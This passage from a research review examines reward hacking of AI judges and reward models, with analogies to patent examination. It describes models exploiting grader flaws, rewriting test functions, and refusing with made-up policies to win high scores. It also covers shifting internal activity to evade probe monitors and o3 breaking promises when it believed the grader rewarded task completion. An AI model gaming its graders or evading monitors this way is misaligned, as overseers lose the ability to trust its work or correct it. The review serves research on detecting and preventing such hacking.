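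The model learned to exploit at least one trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. Lyu and colleagues then set up six runs in which the trick with the highest exposure was not the one with the highest acceptance rate or not the one with the highest frequency. In all six, the model first exploited the trick with the highest exposure.

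So testing the judge alone isn't enough, and its accuracy on ordinary answers can even mislead. Of two related judges, one graded the model's normal answers with 97.9% accuracy and the other with 93.3%. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the other in one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. This is largely consistent with Wang's finding that better judges lose less. Wang's models exploited errors in ordinary-looking solutions, and a judge's accuracy on ordinary solutions helps predict those errors but is a poor guide to how it will grade a bracket.

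Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with the other seven in its group, so an accepted answer gets more weight when the judge accepts few of them. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, that weight is √(7(1 − q) / 8q). It is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers, roughly the rate on the hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, roughly the rate on the easy ones. On an easy problem, a trick mostly competes with correct answers that earn the same reward.

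Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one trick. In two of them, the rule blocked the trick that had prevailed in the original run. Training then exploited a different trick, and the first exploitation came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. This supports the prediction that a check on one trick diverts effort to another, though the evidence comes from very few runs. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement trick in one of the two.

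Because the researchers had to plant the tricks in the model, the study shows which of those tricks prevails, but not how often a model would come up with them on its own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that instead plants known biases in the judge, which should make it easier to see whether training finds an error peculiar to one grader.

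*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a prompt optimizer that packed a judge's favored keywords into every explanation, though nobody had planted that preference in the judge. The optimizer was tuning a system that looked for faulty clauses in contracts, and the judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding faulty clauses.

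This is a clear example of tailoring, but the size of the jump is uncertain. The test sets that scored explanations this way had at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% and 80.0% can't be shares of the same number of cases. The judge had also failed at least one sound explanation for lacking a standard phrase, so some of the gain may have been credit it had wrongly withheld before, much as attorneys argued that avoiding the business-method examiners only corrected those examiners' mistakes.

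### Stronger judges and reference graders

Wang's results and an experiment on open-ended questions both suggest that a better judge leaves less to exploit. In the experiment, reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions in medicine and science. The judge used a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to each question should contain. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading models from different companies as a reference grader.

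At regular checks, the researchers took the rubric items that the model had just started to get credit for and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained under the strong judge was still improving at the end.

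Both judges wrongly gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied a required point, or discussed the right topic without making the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. The judges seem to share a tendency to make these errors, although one of the reference models also sorted the mistakes into types, so the similarity may partly reflect how that model describes them.

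The rubric was still a problem even with the strong judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. After training, the answers covered more of the points listed in the rubric but were less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. Any judge that follows the same incomplete rubric will tend to make this mistake, so replacing the judge won't fix it.

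Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the reference grader also failed. Their reference grader, a large open model called gpt-oss-120b, scored many answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges on these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in writing, which they learned by imitating the reference grader's reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained language models against each judge.

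Most of the models trained with judges that scored immediately eventually got the full 9 points from their own judge, while their scores from the reference grader fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising too, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. From the scores alone, the researchers would have concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem.

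The answers were terrible. When asked for a 350-word essay about personal habits, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused, saying that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a note that the refusal was correct, and made up a policy to match. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the 100 or so answers they read. They tried several changes to the reference grader's instructions, including rules against this pattern, but the grader still gave high scores.

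The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 rated the Llama model's answers above those of a fixed comparison model about 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable system, scored 85%. The trick worked less well on the benchmark's harder technical questions, where the Llama model scored 39%. But a second Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86% on the same questions.

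The smaller judges had imitated the reference grader's reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots, which would explain why the trick fooled the reference grader too. Another experiment supports this. Liu and colleagues trained other reasoning judges on the reference scores alone, and models trained against those judges fooled only their own judge. Among judges with 4 billion parameters, the two versions agreed with the reference grader almost equally well, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, so the imitation seems to have mattered more than accuracy. GPT-4.1 had no role in training the judges, but OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses.

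The European Patent Office is useful for checking American examiners only if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. When a judge is trained to imitate the reference grader, their mistakes are related from the start, so the grader isn't a useful check on the judge. In this experiment, people discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

The benchmark result also shows how much a developer could gain by publishing a comparison graded by a susceptible judge. But none of these experiments measured how developers choose judges, so the prediction that they will choose judges that favor their own products remains untested.

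### Tricks that work on other judges

Zhou's experiment allows a fairly direct test of the prediction that a trained system's score is inflated most with its own judge, less with other AI judges and least with a reference grader, which here is an answer key. After training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts, Zhou showed its wrong answers to judges that had played no part in the training. The last column applies Wang's measure of how much resistance each judge lost.

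| Judge (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Share of rejections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4), used in training | 65% | 91% | 73% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 59% | 83% | 60% |
| Qwen3 (14) | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 76% | 92% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 48% | 57% | 17% |

The training judge lost the most, the other judges lost less, and accuracy by the answer key didn't improve. This supports the prediction, but the other judges differed widely. In the tailoring model, another grader gave a quarter of the training grader's reward when individual error was larger than shared error, and three-quarters when shared error was larger. In percentage points, the Llama judge's acceptance of errors rose about a third as much as the training judge's, the Gemma judge's 60% as much, and the larger Qwen judges' 77% and 97% as much. Acceptance and reward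 aren't strictly comparable, but neither version of the model fits every judge.

Wang ran a similar check with a Llama judge and found that tricks learned from weak judges hardly carried over. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge fooled the Llama judge about as often as ordinary wrong answers did, or less often. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen2.5 judges reduced the Llama judge's rejections by between 7% and 36%, although some of these answers were correct and the software had misread them. Perhaps a weak judge has many flaws that other judges don't share, and training finds one of those first, while a stronger judge has mainly flaws that other judges share. The refusals that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would fit that explanation.

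The prediction that panels of judges will reduce individual errors and leave shared ones assumes that both kinds of error exist, and these results clearly show that they do. Zhou also tried a strict panel of three judges from different model families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it. The panel still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers, hardly fewer than the Llama judge alone, and training directly against such a panel didn't help. This supports the part of the prediction about shared errors.

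### A lenient and a strict judge

A second judge can give higher scores because a trick has carried over or because the answers have really improved. This makes it hard to interpret the experiment in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used open-ended questions from Swiss law exams. An automatic procedure rewrote the instructions given to a language model before each question but left the model itself unchanged. In each of six rounds, the procedure looked at answers that had scored worse than with the original instructions, used the judge's feedback to diagnose the problem, and kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score.

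Elganayni and colleagues did this once with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. They then had both judges grade answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gains over the original instructions, in points out of 100.

| Model answering the questions | Tuned on strict, graded by strict | Tuned on lenient, graded by strict | Tuned on lenient, graded by lenient | Tuned on strict, graded by lenient |
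|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

For all four models, instructions tuned on the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores more than instructions tuned on the strict judge raised the lenient judge's scores. The difference was largest for Qwen3-235B, with gains of 12.06 points and 5.77 points respectively, and smallest for gpt-oss-120b, where it may be noise.

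The paper's explanation is that the two judges gave different kinds of feedback. The strict judge mostly objected to what an answer shouldn't have included, so the rewritten instructions filled up with prohibitions and details from particular practice questions, such as which articles of the Swiss criminal code to leave out of a defamation case. The lenient judge mostly pointed out what was missing, which led to general advice on how to build a legal answer, such as identifying the issues, stating the relevant law, applying it and drawing a conclusion. Such advice should help with a new question whoever grades it.

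Elganayni and colleagues describe the instructions tuned on the strict judge's feedback as overfitted to that judge. Their examples suggest a slightly different problem, overfitting to the practice questions, which would also explain why these instructions raised the strict judge's own scores relatively little. For three of the four models, the strict judge gave higher scores to answers tuned on the lenient judge's feedback than to answers tuned on its own. The tailoring model predicts that a grader will, on average, give higher scores to work fitted to that grader than to work fitted to another. If the higher scores came only from tricks, this result would count against the tailoring model.

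This result is easier to explain if the answers really got better. Elganayni and colleagues read ten of the answers whose scores rose most and found that the originals were weak and the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. In one case, the original instructions had kept the model from applying the right law. On this reading, optimizing against the lenient judge improved the answers more, and did so without exploiting the judge.

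The evidence for this is thin, because the ten answers with the largest gains aren't a representative sample. These answers were also all longer than the originals, so a shared preference for length could have raised both judges' scores even if the legal content didn't improve. The experiment didn't include an independent law examiner, who could have distinguished between the two explanations.

The paper also doesn't show that leniency caused the difference. The two judges come from different companies and differ greatly in size, and the procedure ran only once for each combination. The lenient judge was also one of the four models answering the questions. The paper recommends tuning against permissive judges, which seems premature after a test of two judges. A lenient judge might give broad, useful feedback on law exams but still accept a lone bracket as the answer to a math problem.

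### Do models represent who is grading?

In the experiments so far, a system could learn to please its judge without any notion of being judged, because training reinforces behavior that earned a reward. A patent attorney, by contrast, can adapt to an examiner's known dislikes before receiving any rejections. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

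Graders usually reward what developers and users want, so a model that follows the grader's preferences is hard to distinguish from one that follows the users'. Højmark and colleagues therefore invented disagreements between graders and users. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts, and trained a copy of the model on them until it had absorbed their claims. For example, in these documents OpenAI's automatic grader might reward one way of building a list in computer code, while users prefer another that works equally well. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents described an AI system acting on these preferences.

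Suppose the first copy writes lists in the first style 90% of the time and the second copy does so 20% of the time. This gap of 70 percentage points is in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, and it would be reversed if the models had followed the users. These numbers are invented, but real gaps can be just as large. The average gap in favor of the grader was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b. It was 86 points for a version that another group had trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. A cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, showed a smaller rise, from 2 points to 15.

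Højmark and colleagues also compared four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law grew between the first stage and the last, on average across 14 coding tests. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so later versions weren't just more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

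In the most worrying test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model believed the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
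|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often in the first condition as it had before reading any documents. Most of the difference therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which led the model to keep its promise. This means that its honesty depended on its beliefs about what would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

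The evidence of growth comes from only one training run, and the researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. They checked it on models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but in three of four tests it measured the model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader. It may therefore overstate how much a model favors the grader at any one time. The change between two stages of the same run is more trustworthy because both measurements used the same documents.

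Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the internal activity of other models. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to exploit and those that were harder.

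This narrows one of the differences between trained systems and patent attorneys. The o3 versions changed their behavior after reading about the grader, without having been rewarded for the new behavior. A system like that might not need hundreds of lucky attempts to learn a judge's preferences if it can read about them or work them out from the task.

However, Højmark and colleagues tested beliefs about a single grader. These models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but the study did not test whether they can tell from an ordinary task which of several judges will score it. The prediction that random assignment will fail when a system recognizes its judge requires both abilities, so it remains untested.

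## Do the remedies tried on patent examiners work for reward models and AI judges?

A developer whose model has learned to exploit its judge can try much the same remedies as the patent office. The developer can add judges, vary which one grades, give the judge longer to think, have a second system check the answers, or audit the finished model. Unlike the patent office, the developer can also repeat the training without the remedy and check both models against an answer key. Several groups ran such comparisons in 2026 and measured the effects of some remedies that researchers could hardly test on examiners.

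### Panels of judges

Research on the problem began with single reward models. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained a weaker grader on a reference grader's verdicts, a setup Liu and colleagues later copied. When Gao's team trained a model against the weaker grader, the model's scores from that grader kept rising, but its scores from the reference grader eventually fell. Researchers call this over-optimization.

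An ensemble is a group of reward models or judges whose scores the developer combines. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarizes two 2023 studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which both found that ensembles often reduce over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before being trained as reward models, and that some failures were common to all members.

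Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula to show why. If J judges have errors of the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their average score has a variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

A panel of J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this correlation on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. With six judges and a correlation of 0.42, the formula gives 1.9 independent judges, which matches the paper's estimate for its panel of six. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.42, or about 2.4. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026)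 reached a similar result for a larger panel.

Adding five open-weight judges to the six leading ones raised the figure to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the open-weight judges were less accurate on this test, so the larger panel wasn't necessarily better.

A panel's scores can't reveal the error its judges share. Suppose every judge overrates confident answers by five points. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were five points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. For the same reason, comparing examiners within an art unit can't reveal a mistake they all make.

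In Afrin and Shihab's own experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and a panel of five judges picked the answer with the highest average score. The panel chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for the average single judge. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the panel usually picked a wrong answer even when a correct one was available. More elaborate ways of combining the scores didn't clearly beat a plain average.

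This experiment only selected among finished answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested a panel during training and found that a shared error can make graders too harsh as well as too lenient. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned nothing, and "I don't know" earned half a point. With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made each judge stricter until it accepted only 35% of the answers the model gave before training.

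At that setting, the judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the setting required more than 98%. The Llama model correctly answered twelve such questions among the 750 used in training, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known, though none of those questions had appeared in training. It hadn't forgotten them, since it got 94% of them right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

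A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the models trained on that vote declined to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Although the judges came from different developers, they rejected the same answers. Similarly, some applicants gave up on business-method patents because examiners in that field rejected so many applications.

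A vote among the model's own earlier answers worked much better. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question before training, then rewarded the model for repeating any answer that came up at least 20 times. If no answer came up that often, they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, this did almost as well as training with the answer key, and the models refused only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals. The method depends on the model having realistic confidence, and it failed to match training with the answer key for one overconfident model. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), warns that long training on majority votes can end in template answers or collapse.

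In their experiment with Swiss law exams, Elganayni and colleagues tried a panel for only one of the four models. Their benchmark's panel takes the lowest of three judges' scores. Tuning the instructions on the panel raised its score by 0.79 points out of 100, which is within the margin of error. The same instructions raised the lenient judge's score by 0.99 points and lowered the strict judge's by 0.78. Tuning on just one of these judges had raised that judge's score by more, either 2.79 or 4.20 points depending on the judge. The panel's smaller gains could mean that it was harder to exploit or that it gave less useful feedback. Taking the lowest score also makes the panel stricter than any of its members, so the small gains may be due more to strictness than to combining judges.

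Overall, panels slightly reduced the errors particular to one grader but not the errors graders shared, as the tailoring model predicted. That prediction came only from the model, not from evidence on Europe's three-examiner divisions.

### Monitors and fixed checks

Developers can imitate the second review of class 705 by adding a monitor, a second system that looks for signs of cheating in a model's answers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies what happens when the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward.

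Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems. Code that passed the tests earned 3 points, and code that ran earned another half point. The model could also collect all the points by rewriting the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, it learned to do this in all ten training runs.

Wong and colleagues then added a monitor and penalized the model whenever the monitor flagged an answer. In some runs the monitor was a 235-billion-parameter AI judge that read the code, and in others it was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating.

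Some of the cheating answers changed to suit the judge. Blocks of explanation after the code appeared in 5% of cheating answers without the monitor and in 29% with it. The share with printed lists of test cases, which make the code look properly tested, rose from 5% to 21%. The judge made more mistakes on answers with either feature, but the correlations were tiny, so these features explain only a small part of its failures.

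With the probe, the model first learned forms of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity shifted so that the probe gave the same text lower scores. Patent applicants have no equivalent of this second change, because an examiner reads only the application.

The outcome depended on how much influence the monitor had over the reward.

| Use of the monitor's verdict | Result |
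|---|---|
| Small or infrequent penalties | The model learned to cheat anyway, without needing to evade the monitor |
| Larger or more frequent penalties | Fewer runs ended in cheating, but models trained against a probe learned more evasion |
| Double penalties that rise with the monitor's score | 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers |
| Dropping flagged answers from training, with no penalty | With the probe, internal activity didn't shift, but the model still learned the cheating that the probe missed; with the judge, no benefit |

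Wong and colleagues reduced cheating in two other tasks by lowering the threshold for flagging an answer, replacing some hard problems with easier ones, and using a more capable judge. In one task, the model wrote short biographies and could earn points by inventing facts. The original judge had no effect on cheating there, but the new setup cut it by 86 percentage points. In the other, a medical task, the model could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and the new setup reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without that loophole.

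Without a monitor, 60% of runs on an easier set of programming problems ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the hard set. This fits the prediction that blocking a trick works best when honest work is the easiest option left.

A fixed check applies a mechanical rule, so a model can't pass it by being persuasive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes why one developer came to rely on such checks. An automatic optimizer was rewriting an AI judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of software closer to human ratings. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the system filled in a 3 for everything. Because a 3 was closer to the average human rating than the judge's original scores were, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

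In the developer's later system, each proposed change goes through mechanical checks before an AI judge sees it, and the judge can't overrule a rejection. The checks should stop failures like the empty scoring guide, but only those somebody has anticipated. The system also shows the optimizer the objections to a rejected change and lets it revise the change up to three times. As the paper acknowledges, the optimizer may then learn to satisfy the grader instead of solving the problem, much like an attorney who keeps narrowing a claim until the examiner allows it.

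Models can easily satisfy weak rules. *AgentTune* (2026), a software toolkit for training AI agents, caps a judge's score at 0.2 when an answer shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved. An invented answer that repeats a few words from those documents would avoid the cap. Lyu and colleagues also found that a rule against one trick sometimes led the model to use another.

The class 705 review was only a partial guide to these results, because researchers couldn't tell whether applicants drafted their applications to avoid it. Wong and colleagues could observe evasion directly and found it was common. The Waco reform was a better guide, because some patent owners responded by moving to another single-judge division.

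### Random errors and changing judges

A developer could also switch judges at random during training, so that a trick that works on only one judge often fails. *AgentTune* includes a version of this that picks the wording of the judge's instructions at random for each call, so that a model can't adapt to one fixed prompt. It reports no measured effect, and the judge itself stays the same, so any weakness that doesn't depend on the wording would remain. Its designers also intend the judge mainly for evaluation rather than training.

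None of the experiments discussed here compares a fixed judge with a rotating one. The nearest evidence comes from artificial monitors that Wong and colleagues built by randomly reversing some of the true labels for the programming task. Their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. Versions with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real judge and probe, even when the real monitors had been more accurate before training.

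The result at 90% follows from the average scores. A cheating answer earns 3.5 points. If the monitor catches 90% of them and each one caught loses 3 points, the average is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8. An honest attempt earns half a point for running and has about a 35% chance of earning 3 more, for an average of 1.55. False alarms reduce this by 0.3, to 1.25. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average, and the model can't improve its odds by changing how it cheats. By the same calculation, cheating earns more once the monitor's accuracy falls below about 83%.

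Yue and Vance found something similar with a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. It always gave the same answer the same verdict, so the model could memorize which wrong answers it accepted. After training, the grader accepted about 84% of the model's wrong answers to the practice questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is no more than chance. The model had therefore memorized individual answers without learning a general way to get wrong answers accepted.

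These are the best cases for rotation, because the judges shared no errors. Switching between real judges would leave the errors they have in common. Random errors can also do harm. On one set of trivia questions, Yue and Vance's answer key wrongly rejected more than a third of correct answers, spread over all kinds of question. In four of the six runs with one of the models, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

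There is also a theoretical argument against variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, makes a similar argument with a toy model in which enough variety allows reward-seeking to dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

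To see how this could apply to judges, suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 256 answers per training step. One trick appears in 2% of them and fools one judge 60% of the time but never fools the others. A second strategy, working out what the grader wants, appears in only 0.5% of answers but succeeds 60% of the time with every judge.

| Strategy | Rewards per step, one fixed judge | Rewards per step, ten judges in rotation |
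|---|---|---|
| Trick that fools one judge | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Working out what the grader wants | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With a fixed judge, training reinforces the trick about four times as often as the general strategy, but with ten judges it reinforces the general strategy more often. But the example assumes that the model can tell what each judge rewards. If it can't recognize the judge, it can aim only at what most judges reward, and the general strategy should succeed less often. The theory is also about varied training in general, and ten judges grading the same tasks may not add much variety.

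*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, another theoretical post, also predicts that the result depends on whether a model can distinguish its training environments. The model might learn general strategies, behave differently in each environment, or constantly switch between strategies. If it behaved differently for each judge, it might use headings for Judge A and citations for Judge B, which is how rotation fails in the tailoring model. A developer could make this less likely by choosing the judge independently for each answer and removing any clue to the judge's identity.

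A model can seek reward without cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that considers faking its test results but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended, but it might not if no grader were checking. Rotating graders could therefore reduce visible cheating while making this kind of reasoning more common.

It is unclear how often ordinary training produces reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that it grew during one training run of OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect, but these are only two models, and they were trained in different ways.

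The Waco reform worked largely by discouraging patent owners from suing. A model in training can't decline to be graded, so the reform is weak evidence about how rotation would affect it. Applicants in last-digit art units are a closer comparison, but researchers haven't measured how much those applicants gained by adapting to their examiners.

### Longer reasoning

Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners grant more patents, and probably weaker ones, when they have less time. If AI judges work the same way, letting them reason for longer should make them harder to exploit.

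Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning improves a judge. Liu and colleagues found that training with judges that reasoned for longer produced models with higher scores from a reference grader, but the models trained with reasoning judges earned their high scores by deceiving that grader. Wong and colleagues compared two monitors with and without reasoning. By the end of training, reasoning had made Qwen3 235B more accurate and GLM 5.1 less accurate. When it reasoned, the GLM judge seemed more easily misled by code comments that justified overwriting the tests, perhaps because reasoning gave it more opportunity to accept a bad excuse.

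A more capable judge helped more consistently. Four judges performed about equally well on a test before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy as training went on. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the programming problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B.

The patent result may not carry over to AI judges, because an examiner can use extra hours to search for more earlier inventions, while a judge that only reasons for longer gets no new information. A closer equivalent is probably to give the judge new information, as Yue and Vance did when they showed one of their judges the correct answer. They scored the trained models on a scale where a right answer is worth 100 and "I don't know" is worth 50.

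| Model, on one set of trivia questions | Before training | Judge without the answer | Same judge with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 65.3 | 65.5 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 80.7 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The judge used its default threshold in both cases, so the difference comes from the information it was given. This result agrees with Frakes and Wasserman's finding if that finding is mainly about time to search. But open-ended work often has no correct answer to show the judge, and the nearest substitute would be a tool that searches for evidence.

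### Audits after training

The counterpart of a challenge after the grant is an audit by a reference grader that the developer keeps out of training.

Another AI judge may be too similar to the first for this purpose. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the monitor, its accuracy fell by 43% during training. When Wong and colleagues showed the same answers to three judges not used in training, their accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%, or 70% to 79% as much as the first judge's. This roughly matches the version of the tailoring model with larger shared error, though the measured falls have wide margins of error.

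Even a good reference grader makes mistakes that can distort the audit. If it scores a sound answer too low, every judge that scored the answer correctly will appear too generous, and the judges will seem to share an error that only the reference made. Afrin and Shihab show that two reference graders can solve this problem if their mistakes are unrelated. The developer measures each judge's error against both, and the references' mistakes cancel out on average.

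This is difficult in practice. Afrin and Shihab's two reference models ranked answers to mathematics problems in a moderately similar order (a correlation of 0.42), but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21. For mathematics, they could use an answer key as one of the references, but with 80 pairs of answers their guarantee was still too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise result would need about 100,000 pairs.

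An audit that checks only the overall refusal rate can miss a problem with the judges. Yue and Vance compared models trained by strict judges with models trained with equally frequent random rejections. Per 100 new questions, the first group withheld 25.5 answers they knew and the second withheld 26.6. The lost answers about capitals showed up only when Yue and Vance counted refusals by kind of question. They recommend a similar count before training to see which kinds of correct answer the judge tends to reject.

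*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* suggests planting test cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Its developer had seen agents pass every test by reading stored answer keys, although they could actually solve only 68% of the cases.

Patent research gives little basis for predicting how well audits would work, because no one has tested how later challenges affect lenient examiners' patents. Supervisors at the patent office left many of the errors found in quality reviews uncorrected, and an audit of a trained model would be similarly useless if the developer ignored the findings.

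But a developer who acts on every audit begins to optimize against the reference grader too. Suppose the developer trains ten equally good models and releases the one with the highest reference score. If the reference grader's errors have a standard deviation of two points, the released model's score will be about three points too high on average, even though the developer trained none of the models against that grader.
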